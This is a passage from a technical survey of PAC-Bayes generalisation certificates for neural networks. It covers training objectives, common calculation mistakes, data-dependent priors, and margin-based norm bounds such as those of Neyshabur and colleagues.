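The exact gradient gave the lowest bound on the capped cross-entropy, 0.165, but came second on the error rate because it was computed for the capped cross-entropy. In these runs the error rate was about 3.5 times the capped cross-entropy, so a step that lowers the capped cross-entropy a little lowers the error rate by more. Using the capped cross-entropy in the objective therefore gives the training loss too little weight relative to the KL divergence. The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin form errs towards giving the training loss too much weight, which partly offsets this.

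García-Pérez and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the gradient of the surrogate by the ratio of the two losses, estimated from running averages during training. The certificates improved to 0.325 for the exact gradient, 0.329 for the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin form and 0.345 for the quadratic one. The first two are too close to distinguish with ten random seeds. Tuning a coefficient on the KL term for each objective instead gave 0.315 for all three.

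Searching over the weight on the KL divergence therefore makes up for a loose objective. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, had already reached 0.3155 with the quadratic objective on the same architecture. The exact gradient is useful in practice because it comes close to this figure without the search.

Training a network for a tighter certificate can make it less accurate. Kim and colleagues found this on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, using the version of their method that learns separate mixing weights for each layer. Training for accuracy alone gave a test error of 0.292 and a vacuous bound. Training on the bound lowered the bound to 0.744 but raised the test error to 0.471, because the penalty held the posterior close to an uninformative prior.

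On CIFAR-10, García-Pérez and colleagues obtained their best certificate, 0.738, with a four-layer network of 9,946 weights. Random guessing has an error rate of 0.9. That network's training error was at most 0.587, and they list no test errors. A four-layer network with 316,000 weights reached a certificate of 0.758. For a five-layer network, the exact gradient gave 0.756, while the other two objectives left the posterior equal to the prior, so the KL divergence was zero and the bound was above 0.9.

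If the posterior is initialised at the prior, optimisation can get stuck there because a square-root penalty rises most steeply over the first few nats of KL divergence. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.025, the penalty in the Pinsker form of the bound rises by about 1/2,000 per nat when the divergence is zero, and by about 1/32,000 per nat when it reaches 2,500 nats. Starting from trained weights, as Dziugaite and Roy did, avoids the steepest region.

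García-Pérez and colleagues go too far in describing their CIFAR-10 results as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on that dataset. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, had already obtained 58.2% without a data-dependent prior, by compressing the network. The 73.8% from García-Pérez and colleagues is still a real improvement for posteriors of this type, since Lotfi and colleagues got 89.9%, barely below guessing, when they ran Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' Gaussian method on CIFAR-10 with a data-free prior.

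### Mistakes that invalidate a certificate

Most mistakes in the calculation make the certificate smaller, so they look like improvements. The table shows Dziugaite and Roy's bounds for a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, recomputed with one mistake at a time and exact inversion throughout.

| Calculation | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.161 | 0.989 |
| Prior moved onto the fitted posterior | 0.032 | 0.119 |
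| No charge for choosing σ² | 0.161 | 0.989 |
| No sampling correction | 0.158 | 0.989 |
| Training error of the network without noise | 0.095 | 0.976 |
| *Measured test error, randomised network* | *0.034* | *0.503* |

Tuning the prior on the data used to compute the certificate is the most damaging mistake, and with true labels the result looks excellent. Random labels expose it because the true error rate is then 0.5, and a valid procedure certifies less than that in at most 3.5% of cases. Another sign is a tiny KL divergence together with a low training error. The network at the prior's centre is also worth testing, since it should do no better than guessing if the prior is data-free. In García-Pérez and colleagues' work, that network had a test error of 0.879 on ten classes.

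Omitting the union bound over prior settings barely changes the certificate with 55,000 examples, so one has to read the code to detect it. The omission has occurred if gradient descent adjusts the prior variance σ², or someone picked it from several runs, and K has no matching term. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that including the term makes little difference on a large dataset, since even 42 million combinations of settings would add only 0.0006 to K with 30,000 examples. With 100 examples, choosing among just ten priors adds 0.023. Settings that affect only the posterior need no such term, but someone who samples from several posteriors and reports the lowest certificate should either draw new samples from the chosen posterior or divide δ′ by the number of candidates.

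A certificate reported without N and δ′ probably omits the sampling correction. Repeating the evaluation with another random seed is a quick way to check how noisy the estimate is, though agreement between two seeds doesn't prove that the noise is small. In the example, the correction adds 0.0014 to the training error but almost 0.003 to the certificate, because the inverted kl rises steeply with its first argument when the training error is low.

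**Reporting the surrogate loss.** A bound on capped cross-entropy lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to mistake for a bound on the error rate. This mistake usually shows up as a certificate below the measured test error. For García-Pérez and colleagues' quadratic objective, the cross-entropy bound was 0.171, while the randomised network mislabelled 29.2% of the test images. Converting a cross-entropy bound into an error bound rarely helps. When a prediction is wrong, the correct label had a probability of at most 1/2, and so a cross-entropy of at least 0.69. If the cap is 11.5, a bound of 0.171 corresponds to a cross-entropy of 1.97, which gives an error bound of 2.8. This is vacuous, since an error rate cannot exceed 1.

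One mistake is to put the training error of the network without noise into the formula. This gives a certificate of 0.095 instead of 0.161, but no theorem supports the smaller number. A sign of this mistake is that the training error is exactly the same each time one repeats the evaluation. A milder mistake is to compute the certificate correctly but report it beside the wrong test error. In García-Pérez and colleagues' experiments, the certificate of 0.335 applies to the randomised network, which had a test error of 0.163, and not to the network at the centre of the posterior, which had a test error of 0.096.

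## How good the prior must be, and choosing it with part of the data

With data-free priors, the certificates in the previous section were several times the test error. Finding a better posterior can close only part of this gap, because the prior limits how low the bound can go for any posterior.

### What the lowest bound depends on

For Catoni's bound, the Gibbs posterior attains the minimum, which is

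−(1/λ) log E_π exp(−λL̂) + λ/(8n) + log(1/δ)/λ.

Only the first term involves the prior or the data. It averages exp(−λL̂(w)) over weights drawn from the prior, so the only thing that matters about a network is its training loss. Suppose the prior gives networks with a training loss below r a total probability of p. Then

p·exp(−λr) ≤ E_π exp(−λL̂) ≤ p + exp(−λr).

The left inequality implies that the first term of the bound is at most r + log(1/p)/λ. The right one implies that this term cannot be much below log(1/p)/λ when λr is well above log(1/p). The probability p can be extremely small. For Dziugaite and Roy's network with 600 hidden units, the posterior has a KL divergence of 5,144 nats from the prior. If nearly all networks drawn from it have a training error close to the average of 0.028, such networks have a prior probability of at least about exp(−5,144), or 10⁻²²³⁴.

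Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove a similar result for a wide family of bounds. Their theorem covers any bound that depends on the posterior only through L̂(ρ) and a divergence of the form E_π D(ρ(w)/π(w)), where D is convex, provided that the bound never falls when the divergence rises. (For the KL divergence, D(x) = x log x.) The lowest value of such a bound over all posteriors depends only on how the training loss is distributed under the prior. The proof starts from any posterior and replaces the ratio ρ/π with its average under the prior among networks with the same training loss. This leaves L̂(ρ) unchanged and, by Jensen's inequality, cannot raise the divergence. A search over distributions on a million weights therefore reduces to one over distributions of the training loss, which is a single number.

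If the bound also never falls when L̂(ρ) rises, moving prior probability towards lower training losses cannot make the bound worse. The binary-kl bound and Catoni's bound meet both conditions. The exceptions that Picard-Weibel and colleagues list use more than the average training loss. They include an empirical Bernstein bound by Tolstikhin and Seldin, which uses the variance of the losses, and a bound by Jang and colleagues derived from a betting argument.

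The theorem implies that a dataset with random labels gets the same lowest bound as the real one if the training loss has the same distribution under the prior in both cases. A good certificate on the real labels therefore requires a prior that puts more probability on networks that fit the real labels than on networks that fit random ones. Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that the usual Gaussian priors do this for very deep networks, since in wide networks with random Gaussian weights the output becomes less sensitive to the input as layers are added.

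### The mass needed for a target certificate

For Catoni's bound to reach a target G, the average E_π exp(−λL̂) must be at least exp(λ²/(8n) − λG)/δ. This requirement is weakest at λ = 4nG, where it equals exp(−2nG²)/δ. From this, Picard-Weibel and colleagues derive a condition on the prior. For every α between 0 and 1, networks with a training loss of at most G/(1−α) must have a prior probability of at least

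α·exp(−2nG²)/δ.

If G is below √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), no data-free prior can guarantee the target.

For a certificate of G = 1.5% with n = 60,000 examples and δ = 0.035, 2nG² is 27. With α = 0.1, the prior must assign a probability of at least 5 × 10⁻¹² to networks with a training error of at most about 1.7%. A numerical calculation raises this to a probability of at least 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for networks with a training error below 1%.

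Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that these probabilities are harder to reach than they look. A prior that labels each MNIST image independently at random has less than a 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of an error rate below 1.65%. They also consider a far better prior, which sorts the images into 20 equal clusters, each containing images of only one digit, and guesses only the digit for each cluster. It gets all 20 right with probability 10⁻²⁰, which is still too small.

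But much of this strictness comes from Hoeffding's lemma, and Picard-Weibel and colleagues expect tighter bounds to require less prior mass. At zero training loss, for example, the binary kl bound allows a KL divergence of up to n log(1/(1−G)) − log(2√n/δ), while Catoni's bound with its best λ allows up to 2nG² − log(1/δ).

| Target certificate | Largest KL, Catoni (nats) | Largest KL, binary kl (nats) |
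|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | unreachable | 291 |
| 1.5% | 23.6 | 897 |
| 5% | 297 | 3,070 |
| 10% | 1,197 | 6,310 |

For a certificate of 1.5%, using the binary-kl bound instead of Catoni's lowers the required prior mass from about 10⁻¹¹ to about 10⁻³⁹⁰. A posterior that labels all 20 clusters correctly has a KL divergence of 46 nats and a binary-kl certificate of 0.09%. With 400 clusters, the certificate would be only 1.5%, compared with 8.8% from Catoni's bound. The theorem still holds, but the numerical example reflects the looseness of one bound more than it reflects PAC-Bayes in general.

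### Counting only the directions that matter

The probability that a smooth prior over weights gives to low-loss networks depends on the shape of the loss near its minimum. Suppose the loss has a single minimum and rises quadratically in all d directions. Networks with loss within ε of the minimum then fill an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε, so their prior probability is proportional to ε^(d/2). If λ is proportional to n, networks with loss within about 1/n of the minimum dominate the average E_π exp(−λL̂). The negative log of this average, measured relative to the minimum loss, therefore grows as (d/2) log n, which is 2.6 million nats for 471,000 weights and 60,000 examples.

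Neural networks rarely have such a minimum, because many changes to the weights leave the function unchanged. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces d/2 with a learning coefficient ν that reflects the actual shape of the low-loss region. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, give the expansion as

ν log n − (m−1) log log n + a term that stays bounded as n grows,

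where m is a whole number called the multiplicity. (They write λ for ν.)

To find ν and m, let R(w) be the test loss of w minus the minimum test loss. Then E_π R(w)^s, as a function of s, has its largest pole at s = −ν, and m is the order of that pole. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁w₂ and the correct output is always zero, so that R is proportional to w₁²w₂². If both weights are uniform between 0 and 1, E_π (w₁²w₂²)^s = 1/(2s+1)². This has a double pole at s = −1/2, so ν = 1/2 and m = 2. Here ν is smaller than the d/2 = 1 given by counting weights, because the minimum is a pair of lines, along each of which one weight is free to vary.

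To stay within 5,000 nats at n = 60,000, a network would need ν below about 450, less than a thousandth of the number of weights (471,000). The theory allows this, but we cannot confirm it from the expansion alone, because Watanabe's result holds as n grows with the network fixed, and the bounded term may be large for a network with more weights than examples. Wang and Yang prove finite-sample bounds in terms of ν for Gibbs posteriors and apply them to matrix completion and ReLU networks. The theory helps to explain how a large network can have a small complexity term, but it does not give a number for a certificate, because ν depends on the unknown test loss.

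### What a Gaussian posterior gives up

These results describe the best posterior of any shape. A Gaussian with independent weights loses KL(ρ‖ρ_λ)/λ relative to the Gibbs posterior ρ_λ, where

KL(ρ‖ρ_λ) = λL̂(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) + log E_π exp(−λL̂).

The certificate already requires the first two terms. The third is hard to estimate from prior draws, because hardly any of them land on a good network. Sampling from intermediate Gibbs posteriors ρ_t works better, since

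−log E_π exp(−λL̂) = the integral of L̂(ρ_t) from t = 0 to t = λ.

One runs a Markov chain at each of a series of values of t, records the average training loss, and computes the area under the resulting curve. Because L̂(ρ_t) never rises with t, using the loss at the left end of each step gives an upper estimate of the area, and using the loss at the right end gives a lower one. Both are reliable only if the chains sample from ρ_t, which is hard to check for a network. Chains that start from trained weights and stay near them give losses that are too low, so the estimate overstates how much the bound loses by restricting the posterior to a Gaussian. The estimate can show whether a more flexible posterior is worth trying, but it should not be used in a certificate.

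Correlated weights are one source of loss. If the Gibbs posterior is Gaussian and two weights have a correlation of 0.9, the best posterior with independent weights loses 0.83 nats on that pair, or 415,000 nats for a million weights in such pairs. A real network may lose much less, because weights that barely affect the training loss keep the prior's independent noise and add nothing to this total.

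### A learnable problem on which every prior fails

A good prior may not exist, even for a very easy problem. Livni and Moran, in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, consider classifiers on the whole numbers that output −1 up to some threshold and +1 above it. Fewer than 50 examples are enough for any threshold that fits them to have an error below 1/4 with 99% confidence. Yet for every learning algorithm, sample size and number N, they construct a distribution of examples, labelled by a true threshold, with the following property. For every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution, there is a probability of at least 1/16 that either the KL divergence exceeds N or the test error exceeds 1/4.

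The proof uses Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large structure. The theory guarantees a large set of points on which the algorithm's predictions depend almost entirely on the order of the examples and their labels, rather than on their positions. An algorithm that learns the threshold must then switch its prediction at one of the training points. That point could be in any of a huge number of places, and no single prior can give enough probability to all of them.

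The hard distribution depends on the algorithm, so it matters which of the two is chosen first. If the distribution is fixed first, a finite set of about 1/ε thresholds contains one within ε of the truth, and a uniform prior over that set works for an algorithm that picks from it.

Livni and Moran say that the biggest caveat to their theorem is perhaps its slow dependence on the number of possible inputs. For n possible inputs, the theorem requires the sample size to grow only as fast as log\*(n), the number of times one must take logarithms, starting from n, to reach 1. With base-2 logarithms, log\* of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ is 5. For inputs stored in 32 bits, a uniform prior over all thresholds gives a KL divergence of at most 22 nats, so 10,000 examples with no errors certify an error rate of at most about 0.3%. The theorem rules out a PAC-Bayes explanation of why thresholds are learnable over an infinite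 domain, but it still allows useful certificates on a computer.

It also does not apply to a prior chosen using some of the examples. If an algorithm learns a threshold from half of the data and uses it as both prior and posterior, the KL divergence is zero.

### Training the prior on part of the data

The prior must be independent only of the examples used to evaluate the bound, so the usual way to improve a poor prior is to split the training set, choose the prior with one part, and evaluate the bound on the other.

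1. Split the data at random into a first part with n₁ examples and a second part with n₂.

2. Train a network on the first part by any method and centre the prior on its weights. Fix the prior variance, or a grid of variances.

3. Fit the posterior, usually starting from the prior. This step may use all n₁ + n₂ examples.

4. Evaluate the bound on the second part alone.

*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* gives the binary-kl version. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior ρ,

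L(ρ) ≤ kl⁻¹( L̂₂(ρ), ( KL(ρ‖π₁) + log(2√n₂/δ) ) / n₂ ),

where π₁ is the prior trained on the first part, L̂₂ is the average loss on the second part, and n₂ is at least 8.

Every n in the formula becomes n₂. Preprocessing counts as training, so the averages used to standardise the images should come from the first part or from other data. The user can tune the prior's training freely with a validation set taken from the first part. A user who chooses among several priors by comparing their final certificates needs the usual union bound.

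### Choosing the split

Using more examples to choose the prior brings its centre closer to the final weights but leaves fewer to evaluate the bound. *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) works out this trade-off for a bound linear in the KL divergence. With a random split and a fixed learning method, and apart from a small confidence term, the expected bound falls if the KL divergence per evaluation example falls. A prior that takes half the data must therefore at least halve the KL divergence.

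They also show that splitting the data can give a better bound than the best prior chosen without it. For a fixed learning method, the prior with the smallest expected KL divergence is the average of the method's posteriors over all possible training sets. Computing this "oracle" prior requires knowing the data distribution. In their counterexample, a linear classifier is trained in a single pass over 100 examples, with step size 1/t for example t. Most of the inputs are noise, which accumulates in the weights. Even the oracle prior gives a vacuous bound, but letting the prior depend on the first 24 examples brings the expected bound down to about 0.15.

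The step sizes account for this. The noise from example t enters the weights with variance proportional to 1/t², so the first 24 examples contribute 98% of the total. Choosing the prior with those 24 examples makes the final weights easy to predict and leaves 76 examples for computing the bound.

Stochastic gradient descent on real networks behaves similarly. Dziugaite and colleagues trained one network on all the data and another on an initial share of it. Both started from the same weights and saw the same examples at the beginning of the first pass. Even a modest share made the final weights much more predictable. They measured the squared distance between the two networks' weights divided by the number of remaining examples, which determines the bound when the variances are fixed. The best share was above 20% for a fully connected network on MNIST, and at most 10% for LeNet-5, a small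 convolutional network, on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

To check how good these centres were, they trained other networks on the same initial share of the data, with fresh examples replacing the rest. This approximates the best centre for that share. Once the initial share reached 40%, the fresh examples no longer brought the centre any closer.

With these priors and a posterior centred on the ordinarily trained weights, the bound on MNIST was about 11%. The best earlier bound, which Zhou and colleagues obtained by compressing a network, was 46%. Training longer, to a lower training error, loosened the bound because the extra steps moved the weights in ways the prior could not predict.

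When the posterior was instead trained to minimise the bound, using a much larger share of the data to choose the prior gave better results. Both the bound and the test error kept falling until that share reached about 90%. At that point the procedure is close to holding out a tenth of the data as a test set.

### Results with trained priors

Dziugaite and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units on MNIST by minimising the bound. With a data-free prior, they obtained a certificate of 0.303 and a test error of 0.116. When they used 70% of the data to choose the prior, the certificate fell to 0.031 and the test error to 0.022. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer residual network reached a certificate of about 0.23 and a test error of about 0.20. The same network had a test error of about 0.16 after ordinary training.

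A 2019 preprint by Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvári reported a certificate of 0.023 for the same MNIST architecture, in what looked like a similar setting without a trained prior. Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce this result, even after corresponding with the preprint's authors. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, including two of those authors, later got a certificate more than ten times as large with a data-free prior.

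The table shows the results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues with and without trained priors. They trained the prior's centre by ordinary loss minimisation and used dropout (randomly switching off units during training) because the prior overfitted easily. The MNIST rows use the quadratic objective and the CIFAR-10 rows use Pinsker's.

| Network | Data for the prior | KL/n | Test error, prior's centre | Test error, randomised posterior | Certificate |
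|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | none | 0.1383 | 0.879 | 0.0921 | 0.3155 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 0.0010 | 0.0202 | 0.0202 | 0.0279 |
| MNIST, convolutional | none | 0.1039 | 0.948 | 0.0513 | 0.2165 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 0.0001 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 0.0155 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 0.0007 | 0.1688 | 0.1686 | 0.1954 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 0.0003 | 0.1490 | 0.1475 | 0.1667 |

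The certificate of 0.0279 is less than a tenth of the data-free one and close to the test error of 0.0202. However, the certificates with trained priors appear slightly too small. The convolutional MNIST network had an error of 0.0127 on the 30,000 evaluation examples, so with δ = 0.025 the binary-kl bound is at least 0.0157, even if the KL divergence is zero. The reported 0.0155 is consistent with dividing by all 60,000 training examples, and so are the other MNIST certificates. For the fully connected network, dividing by 30,000 gives a certificate of about 0.0285, or 0.032 if the reported KL/n also used 60,000. The correction is modest, but the mistake is easy to make in code and worth checking for.

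Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues noticed that the KL divergence on CIFAR-10 tended to be smaller for deeper networks, even though they had more weights. They suggest this is because each weight update is shorter in a higher-dimensional space. Picard-Weibel and colleagues offer another explanation, which follows from their theorem. The deeper networks' priors already had a lower loss on the evaluation data, so moving the posterior away from the prior gained less, and the optimiser stopped sooner. This explains the small divergence but not why the deeper networks did better on new data.

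### Reusing the data with differential privacy

The prior can also be trained on the whole dataset if the bound is corrected for the prior's dependence on that data. In 2018, Dziugaite and Roy did this with differential privacy, which limits how much replacing one training example can change the distribution of a procedure's output. A prior trained this way can contain only limited information about the particular training set, so the bound can be corrected by adding a term.

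Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report that the method gave an MNIST certificate of 0.21 for a randomised network with a test error of 0.12. A setting that let the network fit the data more closely halved the test error to 0.06 but raised the certificate to 0.65. The prior came from a noisy form of gradient descent, which is private in the limit of infinitely many steps. They point out that privacy was not guaranteed for the finite number of steps actually run, so these certificates rest on an approximation. Splitting the data avoids this problem and gave much smaller certificates.

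### Certifying a network and explaining it

In the table, the posteriors from trained priors are hardly any better than the networks at the priors' centres. For the fully connected MNIST network, both have a test error of 0.0202. Lotfi and colleagues objected in 2022 that one could stop after training on the first part of the data and use the second part as a test set. Picard-Weibel and colleagues tested this objection on 14 published results. In 13 of them, a held-out bound for the prior's centre was lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate. For the fully connected MNIST network, the held-out bound was 0.0224 and the certificate was 0.0279.

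Their calculation uses the error on the 10,000 test images as if it had been measured on the 30,000 evaluation images. With the true sample size of 10,000, the held-out bound is 0.0241, still below the certificate. The held-out bound also applies to a single network rather than a randomised one.

Defenders of trained priors reply that a held-out bound wastes the examples it reserves. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues want "self-certified" learning, in which every example helps to train the network and the certificate is still valid. That is an advantage if the additional training improves the network enough, but on MNIST the improvement would have to be large. A KL divergence of 30 nats raises the bound from about 0.022 to 0.0285 at the same error rate, so the posterior would have to make roughly a quarter fewer errors than the prior to bring the bound back to 0.022. Ordinary training on nearly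 all the data reduced errors by about that much, to a test error of 0.0152, but those weights would probably be more than 30 nats from the prior.

On CIFAR-10, a nine-layer network trained with a different objective did move away from its prior, and its test error fell from 0.252 to 0.231. Its certificate was 0.373, while the held-out bound for the prior's centre was about 0.26. The held-out bound is the better choice for a user who has tens of thousands of examples and only needs a guarantee. The case for a trained prior is stronger when data are so scarce that holding some out makes the network noticeably worse.

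Dziugaite and colleagues agree that most spare data should go into training if the goal is the tightest guarantee, but they defend trained priors as a way to understand stochastic gradient descent. A held-out bound does not help with that because it "merely certifies that a learned classifier generalizes". A bound with a trained prior also measures how far the remaining examples moved the weights relative to the noise the network tolerates. A small KL divergence shows that the result of training is stable once the network has seen the first part of the data.

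Stability explains why the posterior performs about as well as the prior's centre on new data, but not why the prior's centre performs well. The evidence for that comes from the evaluation examples, as it would in a held-out test. Stability therefore explains the most when the prior is chosen with only a small share of the data, and almost nothing when the share is 90%.

With a data-free prior, a good certificate shows that the prior favoured suitable networks before any data arrived. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that this is true of Lotfi and colleagues' prior, which favours compressible networks, but they credit the success to the idea of compression rather than to PAC-Bayes, which only converts that preference into a numerical bound. Ebtekar and colleagues argue more generally that a preference for some functions prevents overfitting only if it happens to suit the problem, because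 among all possible functions that agree with the training labels, every label for a new input is equally common. Past success with other problems cannot justify the preference without a further assumption, because the same counting argument applies to the sequence of problems. A full explanation of why a network generalises would therefore also have to include why real data suit its prior.

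## From randomly drawn weights to the trained network

Most users deploy a single network, usually the one at the posterior's centre m, but a PAC-Bayes certificate covers only the average over networks drawn around m. In high dimensions almost no draws land near m, so failures confined to a small ball around it would barely change the certificate. The centre usually does better than the draws, but we can't prove anything about one network without an assumption about how it responds to noise, or a different kind of guarantee.

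### Conversions that need little extra theory

Markov's inequality gives only a weak bound for a single draw of the weights. If the test error averaged over draws is at most 0.161, as in Dziugaite and Roy's best bound, then a single draw has a test error above 0.5 with probability at most 0.322.

A majority vote over the posterior is a fixed predictor, and its error is at most twice the average error of the networks, because the vote can pick a wrong label only if at least half of the networks are wrong on that input. The certificate of 0.161 therefore becomes 0.322, and the user has to run many networks for every prediction.

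If the loss is convex in the weights, Jensen's inequality gives L(m) ≤ L(ρ), so the bound on L(ρ) also holds at the centre m, with no extra term. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) point out in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* that typical neural networks do not satisfy this condition. A linear classifier with cross-entropy loss does, but capping the loss makes it non-convex, so this argument needs one of the bounds for unbounded losses.

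### The margin argument

If noise in the weights cannot change a network's confident predictions, a bound on the noisy networks also applies to the network without noise. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) prove this in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*.

The margin of an example is the score of its correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. Let L̂_γ(w) be the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most γ, and let L_γ(w) be the probability that a fresh example has such a margin. At γ = 0 these are the error rates.

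Add Gaussian noise to the trained weights w, and suppose that with probability at least 1/2 it moves every score by less than γ/4, for all allowed inputs at once. The difference between two scores then moves by less than γ/2. If w misclassifies an example, its margin under the noisy weights w′ is below γ/2. If an example has a margin of at most γ/2 under w′, its margin under w is below γ. Therefore

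L(w) ≤ L_{γ/2}(w′) and L̂_{γ/2}(w′) ≤ L̂_γ(w).

The PAC-Bayes bound for the loss with margin γ/2 connects the two right-hand quantities. The posterior in that bound is the Gaussian around w, restricted to noise that moves the scores by less than γ/4. If the unrestricted noise satisfies this with probability Z, the restriction raises the KL divergence to at most (KL(ρ‖π) + log 2)/Z, or roughly double for Z = 1/2. With the older PAC-Bayes bound that Neyshabur and colleagues use, the result is

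L(w) ≤ L̂_γ(w) + 4√( ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(6n/δ) ) / (n−1) ).

The noise appears only in the proof, so nobody has to sample it. The constant is loose, because applying the binary-kl bound and then Pinsker's inequality gives a margin of about √(KL/n), which is a quarter as large.

### How much noise a network tolerates

Consider a ReLU network with H layers of weights W₁ to W_H, at most h units per layer, and inputs of length at most B. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ of a matrix W is the largest factor by which W stretches a vector. We can rescale the layers, without changing the network's function, so that they all have the same spectral norm β, the geometric mean of the original norms.

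Let U_i be the noise in layer i, and suppose ‖U_i‖₂ ≤ β/H. On the way through a layer, the difference between the noisy and the original signal grows by a factor of at most β(1 + 1/H). The layer's own noise adds at most ‖U_i‖₂ times the length of the incoming signal. Since H factors of 1 + 1/H multiply to at most e, the outputs move by at most

e·B·β^(H−1)·( ‖U₁‖₂ + … + ‖U_H‖₂ ).

A Gaussian noise matrix with standard deviation σ has a spectral norm above t with probability at most 2h·exp(−t²/(2hσ²)). A union bound over the layers then shows that, with probability at least 1/2, every noise matrix has a spectral norm of at most σ√(2h log(4Hh)). The total movement stays below γ/4 if

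σ = γ / ( 42·H·B·β̃^(H−1)·√(h log(4Hh)) ).

Here β̃ is a guess at β, accurate to within β/H. The prior must have the same σ and cannot depend on the trained weights, so the proof uses a grid of guesses fixed in advance. The constant 42 is 4√2·e² rounded up, and one of its factors of e allows for the error in the guess.

The grid can be short because the theorem is trivial for extreme values of β. If β^H is below γ/(2B), no score exceeds γ/2 in absolute value, so no margin exceeds γ and L̂_γ(w) is 1. If β^H is above γ√n/(2B), the bound exceeds 1. About H·n^(1/(2H)) guesses cover the values in between. For three layers and 55,000 examples, that is 19 guesses, which add 2.9 nats. The margin γ must also be chosen before seeing the data, or from its own grid.

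With the prior centred at zero and the same variance in prior and posterior, the KL divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), or

882·H²·B²·β̃^(2H−2)·h log(4Hh)·( ‖W₁‖_F² + … + ‖W_H‖_F² ) / γ²,

where ‖W‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of W. Undoing the rescaling gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every w,

L(w) ≤ L̂_γ(w) + O( √( ( B²H²h log(Hh)·Φ(w)/γ² + log(Hn/δ) ) / n ) ),

where Φ(w) = (the product of all ‖W_i‖₂²) × (the sum of all ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖₂²).

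(The printed theorem also divides log(Hn/δ) by γ², which the proof does not support when γ is above 1.)

The product of spectral norms, multiplied by B, limits the length of the output vector. Dividing by γ compares this limit with the margin. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles the scores and the margins together, so it leaves this ratio unchanged. The ratio ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖₂² lies between 1 and h, and is small when a few directions dominate the layer. The factor H² arises because the noise of all H layers adds up, and h log(Hh) comes from the spectral norm of the noise.

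### Why the spectral bound is vacuous

Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is much looser than Dziugaite and Roy's numerical bounds. With three layers of width 600 and 55,000 examples, their bound is about 192 even for the most favourable weights, where B times the product of the spectral norms equals γ and every layer has the smallest possible ratio, 1. The KL divergence is then 127 million nats, and the bound would fall below 1 only with about two billion examples.

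The bound would remain vacuous even with better constants. A Gaussian matrix typically has a spectral norm of about 2σ√h, which is less than half the limit used in the proof. Using that value and removing the two factors of e would still leave a KL divergence of about 520,000 nats, more than nine per training example. For comparison, Dziugaite and Roy's fitted posterior for a network with three hidden layers of 600 units had a divergence of 7,861 nats.

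The bound is so loose because the proof assumes the worst case at every step, with each layer stretching the input as far as possible and the noise pushing the scores in the most harmful direction. The bound also grows with the size of the random initial weights, because the prior is centred at zero.

Trained networks are far from the favourable case. Bazinet and colleagues evaluated a later norm-based bound by Galanti and colleagues on two image networks. The bound on the error rate, which cannot exceed 1, was about 3 million for the MNIST network and 4 × 10¹⁹ for the CIFAR-10 network. They explain that training with cross-entropy keeps increasing the weights, since larger weights lower the loss on correctly classified examples.

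Even as a guide to how the error depends on the architecture, the theorem is weaker than a bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, which replaces √h‖W_i‖_F with the sum of the lengths of the units' weight vectors. Neyshabur and colleagues say that this bound is never worse than their own, and that the two match when all units in a layer have weight vectors of the same length. Norm-based bounds apply to the unmodified trained network and take almost no computation, but I would not use one as a certificate.

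### Noise shaped to the network

The margin argument allows any Gaussian noise, and noise with the same variance in every direction wastes the tolerance of the insensitive ones. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, choose the noise covariance σ²R to make the KL divergence small. They describe the network's sensitivity with a matrix A such that noise u moves no score by more than ‖Au‖₂. Minimising an upper limit on the KL divergence then gives

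R = ( I + (16κ‖w‖²/γ²)·AᵀA )⁻¹, with κ ≈ 4.05,

which puts less noise in the directions where A is large. Each choice of A leads to a bound of the same form as Neyshabur and colleagues', with a different factor in place of h log(Hh).

If A treats all weights in a layer alike, the factor is h². This removes the logarithm of the depth but worsens the dependence on width, as Yi and colleagues note. For three layers of width 600, the factor rises from about 4,500 to 360,000, because ‖Au‖₂ measures a noise matrix by its Frobenius norm, about σh, although its spectral norm is only about 2σ√h.

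If A has rank k, where k is the number of classes, the factor is k. With ten classes and the same constants, the margin in the example would shrink about twentyfold, from 192 to roughly 9. But a matrix of such low rank cannot satisfy the condition on A for all inputs of an ordinary network. In a single layer with output Wx, for example, any noise U that A maps to zero would have to give Ux = 0 for every input x, so U itself would have to be zero. For one fixed input, noise moves the outputs by only about σB√k, but the margin argument must hold for the worst input, which makes the bound depend on the width.

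Yi and colleagues accept that a structured A is valid only for a network whose response to noise matches it, and that other networks need the version with h². Their variants for convolutional layers replace the norms of the full weight matrices with those of the much smaller filters. The paper improves the formulas but reports no numerical bound for a trained network, and nothing in it suggests that the improvements would produce a useful certificate.

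### Disintegrated bounds for a single draw

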